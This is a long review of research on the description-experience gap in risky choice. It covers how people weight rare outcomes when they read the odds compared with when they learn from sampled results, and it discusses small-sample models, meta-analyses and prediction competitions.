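People aren't told the odds of most everyday risks. Someone deciding whether to cross a busy street or back up a hard drive can only go by what happened before. Psychologists call this a decision from experience. They study it by hiding the outcomes and probabilities of a gamble and letting people discover them from results.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses childhood vaccination to illustrate the difference between reading the odds and learning them from outcomes. A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis reads that it causes a seizure in about 1 child in 14,000. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children who were fine. After 1,000 vaccinations, a doctor has a 93% chance of never having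 seen a seizure. If rare outcomes influence people differently depending on how they learned about them, the parent and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same statistics.

### Three experimental designs

A typical experiment shows two unlabelled buttons on a screen. One pays 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and the other always pays 3 points. People can learn about them in three ways:

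- **Free sampling.** People press either button as often as they like without winning or losing anything. Then they make one choice that counts.
- **Feedback on the chosen option.** Every press counts from the start, and people see only the result of the button they pressed.
- **Feedback on both options.** Every press counts, and people also see what the other button would have paid.

When people see only the result of their own choice, trying a button to learn about it can cost them money, and if they give up on it after a bad result, they learn nothing more about it. When they see the results of both options, they keep learning about the one they didn't choose. In free sampling, people try the options with no money at stake and then make a single choice that counts, so this design is the easiest to compare with a choice from stated odds.

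In a 2003 experiment with these two buttons, Greg Barron and Ido Erev gave participants feedback on the option they chose. Participants chose the gamble in 63% of trials on average. When Kahneman and Tversky told people the same odds, with prizes in thousands of pounds, only 20% chose the gamble. Repetition might have caused the difference, because Barron and Erev's participants chose many times and Kahneman and Tversky's chose once.

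### The 2004 sampling experiment

Hertwig and colleagues used free sampling to rule out repetition as an explanation. Of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, half read the odds and half sampled outcomes by pressing two buttons. In each group, 25 students worked on each problem, and each point was worth 2 US cents.

| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble from description | Chose the gamble from experience |
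| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

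In the two problems with an 80% chance, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of getting nothing. All six differences were in the direction expected if rare outcomes had less influence on the students who sampled. The differences averaged 36 percentage points, and all were statistically significant except the one for the 20% chance of winning 4. The choices from experience also closely matched those in Barron and Erev's experiment, with a correlation of 0.93, so the effect did not require repeated choices.

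The students drew few samples, with a median of 15 across both buttons. For the 10% chance of winning 32, the median student drew seven times from the gamble, and 18 of the 25 never saw the 32. If everyone had drawn exactly seven times, about 12 would have been expected to miss it. Of the 19 students who saw the 32 less often than its probability implied, only one chose the gamble, while four of the other six did. When the 32 was a loss, all 12 students who saw it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

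Small samples more often contain too few rare outcomes than too many. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. The expected number of prizes is two per person. About 392 people get fewer than two, 285 get exactly two and 323 get more. The average is still two because some people get four or five. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected.

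A student who saw only zeros from one button and only threes from the other was sensible to choose the threes. The student's mistake, if any, was to stop sampling too soon. Even that is debatable, because the gamble on 32 was better than the sure 3 by only 0.2 points on average, or less than half a cent.

### The size of the gap

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets from experiments with sampling, covering more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. A choice counted as consistent with overweighting rare outcomes if the person took the option with an attractive rare outcome or avoided the option with an unattractive one. Such choices were 9.7 percentage points more common when people chose from description than when they chose from experience. The gap went in this direction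 in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison.

This gap is much smaller than the 36 points found in 2004. It was about 20 points when one of the options was safe, and grew as the rare outcome became rarer, but there was almost no gap when both options were risky. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. Only 28% of the choices included a safe option, and two studies supplied more than half of the choices between two risky options.

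The scoring may also hide part of the gap in problems with two risky options. When a 20% chance of winning 4 competes with a 25% chance of winning 3, both wins are fairly unlikely, but the scoring counts only the 20% chance as rare. Wulff and colleagues therefore also measured how often prospect theory predicted choices correctly with the 1992 parameters, which overweight all small probabilities. The share of correct predictions was 13.4 percentage points lower for choices from experience than for choices from description. By this measure, the gap was smaller when both options were risky but did not disappear. One of the largest gaps in 2004, at 52 points, was in a problem with two risky options where the rare prize had a chance of only 2.5%.

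People typically took few samples. When they could decide when to stop, they took a median of 20 draws (14 when one option was safe and 22 when both were risky). In 36% of trials, they stopped without having seen every possible outcome.

A small sample also makes a choice look easier than it is, because luck exaggerates the difference between the options. In people's samples, the lower average payoff was typically about 40% below the higher one, while the expected values in the problems that stated the odds typically differed by only 19%. People who sampled chose the option with the higher average payoff in their own sample more often than people who read the odds chose the one with the higher expected value. The samplers did so 89% of the time when they had missed an outcome and 66% of the time when they had seen them all, compared with 55% for those who read the odds.

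People could shrink a small sample further by giving recent outcomes more influence than older ones, an effect called recency. In the 2004 experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. Wulff and colleagues found recency when people decided when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Forgetting alone can't easily explain this, since the fixed samples tended to be longer and so left more to forget. People may stop once they have seen something decisive, in which case the last few outcomes would match their choice even if they remembered all of them equally well.

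### Two meanings of underweighting

Suppose someone draws 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32, sees the 32 once (5% of the time), and then chooses as if the chance were 8%. This person underweights the win relative to its true probability but overweights it relative to how often they saw it.

Hertwig and colleagues used "underweighting" to mean giving an outcome less weight than its true probability warrants. Their critics object that this combines the information people happened to collect with how they used it. The difference between the groups in 2004 is therefore weaker evidence of error than it looks, because the groups had different information. Someone who had never seen the 32 could not underweight it in prospect theory's sense.

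Averaging across people can make the problem worse. *Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) describes a group in which each person draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. Half never see the prize, and half see it once, which is 20% of their draws. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, a 20% chance of a gain has a weight of about 26% and an outcome that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the group's average weight is 13%. People who read that the chance is 10% would give it a weight of 18.6%, even though they use the same formula.

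Researchers have tried several ways to give both groups the same information:

| Method | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Raise the stakes tenfold, so that people sample more | 13 |
| Require a large number of draws, such as 100 | 15 to 20 |
| Require many draws from a set that matches the true odds exactly | 19 and 23 |
| Describe to one person the frequencies that another person drew | 5 and 10 |

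Each method has drawbacks. Describing one person's sample to another can make the choice trivial. If the first person never saw the 32, the second chooses between 0 for certain and 3 for certain, and any gap disappears. Requiring a fixed number of draws means people no longer decide when to stop, which may change how they process the outcomes.

Wulff and colleagues avoided these difficulties by analysing the trials in their pooled data in which people had, by chance or design, seen the outcomes at close to their true frequencies. Six choice problems had enough such trials to analyse separately, and the gap remained in five of them. Unrepresentative samples, though the largest known cause of the gap, are therefore probably not the only one.

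Part of the rest may come from uncertainty. Someone who has drawn 3 points a hundred times in a row still does not know that the button always gives 3, while someone who reads "3 for certain" does. Many people dislike unknown probabilities, and that dislike alone could make them choose differently.

### Choices after a complete sample

Aydogan and Gao removed both the sampling error and this uncertainty. Their 89 students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam made a series of choices that revealed how much each valued different sums of money. Each student then chose seven times between a sure sum and a gamble with two prizes, typically about €58 and €160. They calculated the sure sum for each student so that someone who gave each probability its true weight would be indifferent between the two options. Choosing the gamble therefore implied overweighting the probability of the larger prize, and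 choosing the sure sum implied underweighting it.

Each option was an urn of 20 balls. One group read what the urns contained. The other had to draw every ball from both urns, one at a time and without putting any back, and could take notes, so both groups could know the exact odds. Ten students played one of their choices for real money.

The students who drew the balls made fewer choices consistent with overweighting rare outcomes, so there was a description-experience gap even without sampling error. But experience did not clearly reverse the overweighting. When the chance of the larger prize was 5%, 10%, 90% or 95%, these students showed no statistically significant bias in either direction, though they significantly underweighted a 20% chance.

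Aydogan and Gao also fitted a weighting curve to the choices, and it had the usual shape in both groups. With the average parameters they report, a 5% chance of the larger prize has a weight of about 10% after description and 5% after drawing the balls. A 5% chance of the smaller prize has a weight of about 41% after description and 33% after drawing. After a complete sample, then, almost all the overweighting at a probability of 5% is of the worse outcome. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference in shape between the two groups' curves could be zero.

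People may have opposite biases even when their average judgment is close to the true probability. Of the students who drew the balls, 42% mostly overweighted rare outcomes of both kinds, and 23% mostly underweighted them. In the description group, 51% mostly overweighted them and 9% mostly underweighted them. Bids for insurance against a 1% risk had also formed two clusters, with few bids near the average.

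Results from other experiments conflict even on the direction of the difference. According to Aydogan and Gao, Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues found weaker overweighting after experience than after description when they told people which outcomes were possible. Two studies closer to the original sampling design found stronger overweighting after experience. Wulff and colleagues collected 32 analyses of how people weight probabilities after sampling. Twelve found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, three found overweighting weaker than under description, one found nearly accurate weights, and two were inconclusive.

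Researchers largely agree that people who take small samples often choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, mainly because they have seen those outcomes too seldom or not at all. They still disagree about what people do when they have seen a rare outcome at its true frequency. The evidence more often suggests that people still overweight such outcomes, so it does not support a general rule that experience makes people underweight them. Experiments differ on whether people overweight them more or less than when they are told the odds.

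### One described option and one sampled option

People often have to choose between something they have used and something they have only read about, such as a familiar medicine and a new one. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur studied such choices in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (2025), which reports two experiments, with 219 students in Germany and 248 people online in the United States. Some participants read the odds of both options, some sampled both, and some read about one and sampled the other. The analysis included 108 choices from each person.

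The groups that only read or only sampled did not show the usual gap. In the first experiment, 49% of choices from description and 55% of choices from experience were consistent with overweighting the rarest outcome, the reverse of the 2004 result. In the second, the figures were 53% and 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tiede and colleagues attribute this to longer sampling than in earlier studies and to a set of problems in which, mostly, both options were risky. Wulff and colleagues had found almost no gap in such problems.

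Tiede and colleagues also estimated how people weighted the frequencies they had seen. With the parameters from the first experiment, an outcome that made up 10% of a person's draws had a weight of about 18%, compared with about 14% for a stated chance of 10%. People who had sampled enough to see the rare outcomes appeared to overweight them more than people who had read about them.

When one option was described and the other sampled, this difference disappeared. Whether the rarest outcome belonged to the described option or the sampled one made no reliable difference, and people did not favour either kind of option. Their weights for both options mostly fell between those of the other two groups. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people represent the two options similarly so that they can compare them.

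This probably depends on how much people sample. Participants in this group typically drew 15 to 19 times from the sampled option. In a simulation based on the fitted model, a gap of 1.5 percentage points remained after 20 draws, compared with 4.9 points after five. An earlier experiment by Eyal Ert and Stefan Trautmann had found a gap between a described and a sampled option with identical odds, but their analysis did not account for what each participant had drawn.

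### Stated odds combined with feedback

People can also learn about an option from both the stated odds and its outcomes. Suppose they choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, with the odds on the screen and the results visible after each choice. At first they tend to prefer the sure loss, as they would if they overweighted the rare loss. Within a few trials, they tend to take the gamble instead.

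The sure option loses 1 every time, while the gamble usually loses nothing. After ten trials with results shown for both options, 60% of people will have seen the sure option lose 10 in total and the gamble lose nothing. Unlike people who only sample, the participants know that the gamble can lose 20 and how likely that is, so ignorance of the risk cannot explain the reversal.

Both options lose 1 on average, so neither preference is a mistake by expected value. The change of preference after a short run of results is harder to defend, because someone who trusts the stated odds learns nothing about the next trial from those results.

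Tiede and colleagues report that other studies that gave people both stated odds and results for every option also found that people relied mainly on the results. But feedback does not undo every preference formed from stated odds. In Zeisberger's experiment, people who knew the odds and saw the result of each choice kept preferring the gamble that lost less often through all 50 rounds. Feedback seems to matter most when a short run of results looks very different from the stated odds, which usually happens when an important outcome is rare.

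### Probabilities below 1%

Few experiments have tested very small probabilities. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) looked for them in earlier laboratory tasks and found none much below 0.5%. Most of the probabilities in those tasks were 5% or higher.

Sampling experiments can't easily test much lower probabilities. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble has a 0.1% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and would need almost 7,000 draws to have an even chance. With short samples, nearly everyone would choose without knowing the outcome existed, and the few who saw it would greatly overestimate its frequency. Such an experiment could show how people behave when they are unaware of a risk, but not how much weight they give a tiny probability they have learned accurately.

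The stakes are also small. The largest loss in the 2004 experiment was 32 points, or 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on whether participants were paid according to their choices, but we can't tell from payments this small what people would do with their savings at risk. Larger stakes might make people draw more before choosing, since they drew 33 times instead of 11 in the experiment that raised the stakes tenfold.

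### Taleb's objection: losses without a fixed limit

Even with very large stakes, a laboratory gamble pays a fixed sum if an event happens, whereas a war, an epidemic or a market crash has no fixed size. Knowing how likely such an event is therefore does not tell people how much they stand to lose. Taleb (2019) considers this difference essential in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*.

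The expected loss from events above some threshold is the chance of exceeding the threshold multiplied by the average loss when that happens. If losses follow a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the average loss beyond a very high threshold is only slightly larger than the threshold itself. In many fat-tailed distributions, the chance of a loss greater than K falls roughly in proportion to K raised to the power −α, where α is a constant greater than 1. The average loss beyond a high threshold K is then

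K × α / (α − 1)

If losses follow a power law with α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an illustration, losses above a threshold average about 7.7 times that threshold. Suppose the true chance of losing more than 1,000 is 1%, but someone thinks it is 2% and plans for a loss of exactly 1,000. They expect to lose 20 on average from such events, but the correct figure is about 77. People can therefore overestimate how likely a disaster is and still underestimate their average loss from it.

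In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb describes how the investment bank Morgan Stanley correctly predicted the subprime mortgage crisis but still lost billions. It had arranged its positions to profit from a moderate fall in the market, and the fall was much deeper.

Taleb accepts that experiments consistently find that people overweight small stated probabilities, but he objects to the conclusion that people therefore worry too much about real disasters. His objection is fair, since experiments with fixed payoffs cannot establish that conclusion, but it does not show that people worry too little. Showing that would require evidence about the losses people expect and the precautions they take.

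Taleb criticizes studies of stated odds and judged probabilities, not experiments in which people learn from outcomes. Open-ended losses add to the concern about small samples in those experiments. Someone with a short record of floods has probably seen too few of them, and probably none as large as the worst that could happen.

### An experiment with a chance of losing everything

Perfors and Van Dam told people the odds, which let them test much smaller probabilities and a more drastic loss. In their first experiment, 519 people online started with 3,000 to 7,000 points and chose between two options. For one group, the less risky option was a 50% chance of winning 5 points, with nothing to lose. The riskier option offered more but carried a chance on the order of 1 in 1,000 of losing every point. For the other group, even the less risky option carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything,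 and the riskier option made that loss fifteen times as likely.

When one option had no risk, people slightly preferred it, although the result was barely statistically significant. When both carried some risk of losing everything, a clear majority chose the riskier one. Perfors and Van Dam suggest that people noticed whether a risk existed but largely ignored whether it was 1 in 10,000 or 15 in 10,000, and so compared the options by their gains.

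The riskier option had a higher expected value than the safer option for people with fewer than 5,000 points, and a lower one for people with more. But people with 7,000 points, who had more than twice as much to lose, chose much like people with 3,000.

Participants also chose a strategy for 2,000 plays. When both options could lose everything, choosing the riskier one every time meant a 95% chance of losing everything at least once, compared with 18% for the less risky one. The riskier strategy would also have left them with about 3,000 fewer points on average. Yet among the large majority who stuck to a single option, slightly more chose the riskier one. This preference was weaker than for a single play, so people may have considered repetition somewhat, but not nearly enough.

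"Losing everything" was still a small loss. The points were worth 10 US cents per thousand, so people had 30 to 70 cents to lose at the start, and they also received a guaranteed $1.25. In the 2,000 plays, a player who lost every point continued from zero and could start winning again.

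## Models of choice that rely on a few remembered outcomes

Psychologists use the term "reliance on small samples" for the hypothesis that people choose based on the few past outcomes that come to mind. A rare outcome would usually not be among those few, so even someone who has seen it many times could neglect it. People who stop sampling early may instead neglect it because they have never seen it.

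In its simplest form, the hypothesis is an algorithm with three steps:

1. Recall N past outcomes of each option, with every past outcome equally likely to come to mind.
2. Average the recalled outcomes of each option.
3. Choose the option with the higher average.

### What the algorithm predicts for L and W

Suppose a person has seen thousands of plays of gamble L, which pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −150 with probability 0.01. They can play again or do nothing, and they decide by averaging five outcomes they recall. All five are gains with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and the person then plays because the average is +1. Otherwise, at least one loss brings the average to −29.2 or lower, and they decline. Gamble W reverses the signs, paying −1 with probability 0.99 and +150 with probability 0.01. The same person declines W 95.1% of the time and plays only after recalling at least one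 large gain. Judged by expected value, they usually make the wrong choice on both gambles. Seeing another thousand plays would not help, because they would still recall only five outcomes.

| Outcomes recalled (N) | Chance of choosing L over nothing | Chance of choosing W over nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 68 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
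| 150 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| 152 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | about 13% | about 87% |

The chance that a player who recalls N outcomes of L will choose it equals the share of players who are ahead after N plays, since both depend on the total of N random outcomes. An experienced player who recalls five outcomes therefore chooses like a new player who has played five times. As with actual plays, the chance rises again once N is large enough for the small gains to cover one loss.

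The size of the rare loss hardly matters in this model. With five recalled outcomes, a loss of 150 and a loss of 150 million give the same prediction, because either one decides the choice if it is recalled and has no effect otherwise. Only a loss of 4 or less would change the prediction, since four gains of 1 could then offset it. The frequency of the loss matters much more. If the chance of losing 150 rose from 1% to 10%, the chance of choosing L would fall from 95% to 59%.

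How small a sample must be to neglect a rare outcome depends on the outcome's probability. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the condition under which most samples contain no outcome of probability p:

N < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

A random sample of up to 3 past outcomes is more likely than not to miss an event with a 20% chance. The limit rises to 6 outcomes for a 10% chance, 13 for a 5% chance and 68 for a 1% chance. A person could therefore recall dozens of outcomes and still usually choose as if a 1% risk did not exist.

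If people rely on a few remembered outcomes, frequent mild penalties should deter them better than rare harsh ones. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) cites a study of college exams in which proctors delayed drawing up the seating map that could later help prove cheating. Instead, they moved students who seemed to be looking around to the front row, which took each student about a minute, and cheating fell.

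### The prediction competitions

A model with an adjustable N can be fitted to many existing results, so predicting new choices is a harder test. Erev, Ert and colleagues report three prediction competitions in *A Choice Prediction Competition* (2010): one on choices from description, one on single choices after free sampling, and one on 100 repeated choices with feedback on the chosen option. The organisers drew 60 problems at random, each a choice between a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble, and published how Technion students had chosen. Other researchers then submitted computer programs to predict how different students would choose in 60 new problems.

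Two of the published problems resemble W and L, although all their payoffs are gains. In both, the gamble's average payoff is almost the same as the sure amount.

| Gamble | Sure amount | Chose the gamble from description | Chose it after free sampling | Chose it over 100 trials with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance of 16.5, otherwise 6.9 | 7.0 | 85% | 25% | 18% |
| 99% chance of 20.8, otherwise 8.9 | 20.7 | 25% | 65% | 63% |

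The algorithm with N = 5 predicts 5% for the first gamble and 95% for the second. It correctly predicts the direction for both kinds of choice from experience, but people were much less consistent than it predicts. If they chose at random three times in ten, the predictions would become 18% and 82%. The 82% is still too high for the choices with feedback, perhaps partly because some people stopped choosing the gamble after a bad result, which psychologists call the hot stove effect.

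The organisers scored each model by the number of people an experiment would have needed to predict the new choices equally well. For choices after free sampling, the simple algorithm with N = 5 scored 14.5. The winning entry, which averaged four rules, two of which relied on small samples, scored 25.9. For repeated choices, the best model was a benchmark the organisers had posted, which scored 47.2. It assumes that people explore at random at first, then recall up to eight outcomes, always including the latest. The winning entry, based on a general theory of memory, scored 32.5.

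The best model for choices from description was a version of prospect theory that allows for inconsistent answers. It scored 81 on those choices but only about 2 on each kind of choice from experience, which is worse than predicting an even split in every problem. So people who learn from outcomes do not seem to use the same weights as people who read the odds.

The competitions were weaker evidence about what happens in memory. A model that used gradual learning instead of recalled samples tied for second place among the entries for repeated choices. Every problem also included a sure amount as an option, and the description-experience gap is largest in choices of that kind.

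Later competitions were broader. According to *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), entrants in a 2015 competition had to capture 14 known departures from rational choice in a single model. For example, people give rare events too much weight when a problem is described to them and too little after they get feedback. Erev and Marx count four competitions won by models that assume people rely on small samples, the latest of which was reported in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019).

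### Tests on new tasks

In *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization* (2023), Erev, Ert and colleagues compared several small-sample models with prospect theory and other classical models in a preregistered study of 120 new tasks. The best-performing models sampled from across a person's past experience rather than mainly from the latest results. Treating sample size as a stable personal trait made the predictions worse, which suggests that the same person relies on more outcomes in some tasks than in others.

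If people recall whole occasions, with the results of every option, the hypothesis also predicts that their choices will depend on whether the options do well at the same times. When two risky options do well at different times, at least one will look good in almost any small sample, but when they rise and fall together, both will often look bad. In an experiment that Erev and Marx describe, people chose 100 times between a sure 0 and two risky options with similar average payoffs. They took the sure 0 only 12% of the time when the risky options tended to move in opposite directions, but 34% of the time when the options moved together. Theories that value each option separately, such as prospect theory, do not predict this difference.

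Relying on small samples could also explain why feedback changes people's choices even when the odds are on the screen. Erev and Marx report choices between a sure 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with a 1% chance and 1 otherwise, so both were worth 2 on average. People took the gamble 55% of the time in the first five trials, before they saw any results, and 41% of the time once feedback began. The drop fits this explanation, but people who relied only on five past outcomes would have taken the gamble about 5% of the time.

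### The wavy recency effect

The simplest explanation for relying on a small sample would be that people forget older results. If they remember only the last few, a rare loss should deter them most on the next trial, and less and less after that.

Data from 128 people in two earlier experiments, which Erev and Marx discuss, show a different pattern. Each person chose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and saw the results of both options every time. People were least likely to respond to the rare outcome (for example, by avoiding the gamble after a rare loss) three trials after it happened, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 trials after it. Researchers call this the wavy recency effect. A memory that simply fades cannot produce it, because the outcome's influence would only decline.

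Ori Plonsky and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people look for past occasions that resemble the present one, and judge the resemblance partly by the latest run of results. Consider a gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 1, so that it loses 0.1 on average. A person about to make the 64th choice compares the last three results with earlier runs of three:

| Last three results | Similar earlier occasions, on average | Chance that the gamble's average on those occasions was positive |
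| --- | --- | --- |
| Three gains | 44 | 49.5% |
| Two gains and a loss, in a particular order | fewer than 5 | 59% to 60% |

A recent loss makes the situation unusual, so the person has fewer similar occasions to remember. A smaller set is more likely to contain no loss, so the person tends to take the gamble again. This explains the dip soon after a rare outcome more directly than it explains why the peak comes 11 to 16 trials later.

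Looking for similar past occasions is sensible when results follow a pattern. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, imagine an option that pays +4 on every fifth trial and −1 on the others. Most people would surely choose it on trial 100, when the +4 is due, because they have seen it pay after every run of four losses. A model that samples all past trials at random predicts that only 29% would. Random sampling is therefore at best an approximation for settings with no visible pattern, where no past occasion is a better guide than any other. The broader idea that people rely on similar occasions is harder to test, because they could judge similarity in countless ways. Erev and Marx say they do not offer it as a theory with testable predictions.

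### Gradual averaging and a short-sighted minority

People could also neglect rare outcomes without storing individual memories at all. In the standard learning model, a person keeps one running value for each option and updates it after every result:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest result

The value is an average over a long history if α is close to 0, but only the last result or two matter if α is close to 1. Suppose someone with an α of 0.9 sees the results of L whether or not they play it. After a long run of gains, their value for L is +1. A loss takes it to −134.9, and the next three gains bring it to −12.6, −0.4 and then +0.9, at which point they are ready to play again.

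Mikhail Spektor and Dirk Wulff used this model in 2021 to reinterpret an experiment by Ofir Yakobi and colleagues. In the experiment, 246 people chose repeatedly between a safe option and two risky ones that occasionally lost 20 points. A "tax" on the better risky option sometimes drove people to the worse one. In one group, raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 points increased the rate of accidents from 2.6% to 3.8% of choices. Yakobi's team had attributed the behaviour to reliance on small samples. Spektor and Wulff estimated α separately for each person. About 32% of participants had values of 0.85 or more, and the rest had values near 0. On this account, a very short-sighted minority made most of the reckless choices.

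Erev and colleagues replied by comparing the two explanations on the same data. Both models assumed that people sometimes choose at random and differed only in whether people averaged gradually or sampled past trials. Erev and colleagues estimated each person's parameters under some tax levels and used them to predict that person's choices under another. The sampling model gave better predictions for 157 of the 246 people, or 64%.

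The sequence of choices also fitted sampling better than gradual averaging. In two of the groups, people were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had given the best result on the previous trial. Sampling predicted a difference of about that size, while gradual averaging predicted 41 points. Participants' sensitivity to the latest result did not fall into two clusters either.

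This is good evidence against the simple averaging model, but less conclusive against averaging itself. Participants repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, more than either model predicted. When Erev and colleagues simulated people who averaged gradually but often repeated their last choice out of habit, the averaging model described them poorly. For simulated people who repeated themselves 90% of the time, the model estimated that they chose at random 70% of the time, although the true figure was 1%. The sampling model was much more accurate when habit was present. Real people who average gradually and have strong habits would therefore also make the averaging model look poor, so a fairer comparison would add habit to both models.

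### Small samples that look like overweighting

Shteingart and Loewenstein (2015), in *The Effect of Sample Size and Cognitive Strategy on Probability Estimation Bias*, argue that small samples don't always lead to underweighting, and that the direction of the bias depends on how people use the sample. If people recall five outcomes of W and then choose whether to take it, about 95% refuse. But if they state W's value as the average of those five outcomes, the group's mean is +0.51, exactly the expected value, because the few who recall a windfall give very high figures.

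They also consider it implausible that a tiny change in sample size should reverse a prediction. For example, most samples of 13 miss an outcome with a probability of 5%, while most samples of 14 include it. This objection is strongest against a model in which everyone uses the same sample size, N. In the version that Erev and colleagues fitted to choices after free sampling, N varied evenly between 1 and 9, so predictions change gradually instead of jumping. Shteingart and Loewenstein propose instead that people learn step by step and reset the starting point of their estimates, and show that this predicts underweighting more reliably.

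Whether a person seems to underweight or overweight a rare prize also depends on the alternative. Suppose gamble A has a 10% chance of paying 15 and otherwise pays 5, so it is worth 6 on average. A person recalls five outcomes of each gamble and chooses the option with the higher average. If the alternative is a sure 6, they choose A only when they recall at least one 15, which happens 41% of the time, so they seem to underweight the prize. Now replace the sure 6 with gamble B, which has a 25% chance of paying 24 and otherwise pays nothing. B is also worth 6 on average, but the person now chooses A 64% of the time and seems to overweight the same prize. The prize has almost no effect on this second choice. A usually wins because five outcomes of B often include no more than one 24, and five 5s are enough to beat that.

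Earlier studies had found this kind of reversal. *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making* (Haines, Kvam and Turner, 2023) reports that Andreas Glöckner and colleagues found the usual gap in 2016 when one option was certain, and a reversed gap when both were risky. David Kellen and colleagues also found a reversed gap that year in a study of more than 100 people who faced the same gambles in both forms.

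Heilprin presented a direct test of the small-samples explanation, *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, at the Technion in September 2026. According to this explanation, people who recall a few outcomes compare which option's sample is better rather than estimating each option's average value, so common outcomes dominate the comparison. Depending on the options, the result can look like underweighting of rare outcomes, overweighting or neither. In two preregistered experiments with 674 people and a reanalysis of 29 earlier studies, the hypothesis correctly predicted when the gap would appear, disappear or reverse. The reversals support the hypothesis more strongly than another demonstration of the usual gap would, because a general tendency to underweight rare outcomes after experience could not explain them.

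Another possible explanation is that people learn probabilities imperfectly. Researchers who estimate decision weights after sampling usually assume that people know exactly how often they saw each outcome. Haines and colleagues instead assume that a person's estimate of an outcome's probability rises when they see the outcome and falls when they don't. Suppose each draw moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward 100% for the outcome seen and toward 0% for the others. The estimate is then at least 20% for an outcome seen on the last draw, but about 2% for one seen only once, ten draws before the end. The same outcomes can therefore lead to overweighting or underweighting, depending on their order. Models of this kind explained the choices of 104 people across 114 gambles better than differences in probability weighting alone. Heilprin's test rules out these models only if they fail to predict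 the same reversals.

### Outcomes that people imagine

People who read the odds have no past outcomes to recall, but several theories assume that they imagine some. If they imagined five outcomes at the stated rates, about 95% would refuse W, but people tend to do the opposite when the stated chance is small. Either they imagine rare outcomes more often than the stated rates imply, or something other than a small sample guides these choices.

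In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to type out such samples. In two online experiments, 52 and 51 people read about a pair of gambles and spent two minutes typing outcomes as if each gamble were played repeatedly. They typed about 25 outcomes per gamble and then chose between the two gambles.

Participants typed rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom. Lines that Spicer and colleagues fitted to the responses imply that an outcome with a stated chance of 1% made up about 7% of responses in the first experiment and 11% in the second. But the first outcomes people typed showed no such bias and closely matched the stated probabilities. The size of an outcome made no detectable difference once its probability was taken into account. That counts against utility-weighted sampling, the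 theory that extreme outcomes come to mind more often because they matter more, although the gambles may not have been extreme enough to test it properly.

Adding the typed outcomes to the stated odds raised the share of correctly predicted choices from 66.9% to 72.1% in the first experiment and from 77.5% to 80.4% in the second.

The unbiased first responses are a problem for sampling models. If people imagined ten outcomes, with the rare prize coming up at a rate of 7%, they would imagine the prize at least once about half the time, which is enough to make a long shot attractive to many people. At the true rate of 1%, they would imagine it less than 10% of the time. If people normally imagine only one or two outcomes before choosing, the bias that Spicer and colleagues found would appear too late in the sequence to explain why people overweight small stated chances. Models in which people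 sometimes treat all the listed outcomes as equally likely fit the full sequences better than models that sample at the stated rates, but they do not predict unbiased first responses.

Typing outcomes may also have changed people's preferences. In the second experiment, people chose both before and after typing, and the share who preferred a 1% chance of 101 to a sure 2 rose from 52% to 70%. In the earlier experiment, feedback had made the same gamble less popular. Seeing real results and imagining possible ones thus seem to push people in opposite directions, perhaps because real results seldom include the prize and imagined ones include it too often. However, the second experiment had no control group that chose twice without typing in between. In earlier data from people who chose twice without typing, Spicer and colleagues found no overall increase in risk-taking.

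The overproduction could also come from the task. People asked to produce random sequences tend to avoid repeating themselves, and in the first experiment 57% of responses repeated the one before, compared with an expected 63%. Someone who feels they have typed "1" too many times in a row will eventually type "101". Rare outcomes could therefore be too common in what people type but not in the thoughts that guide an ordinary choice. The experiments also used described gambles, so they don't show whether people who have learned from real outcomes recall them at their true rates, as the small-samples algorithm assumes.

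## Experiments on extreme, vivid and emotional outcomes

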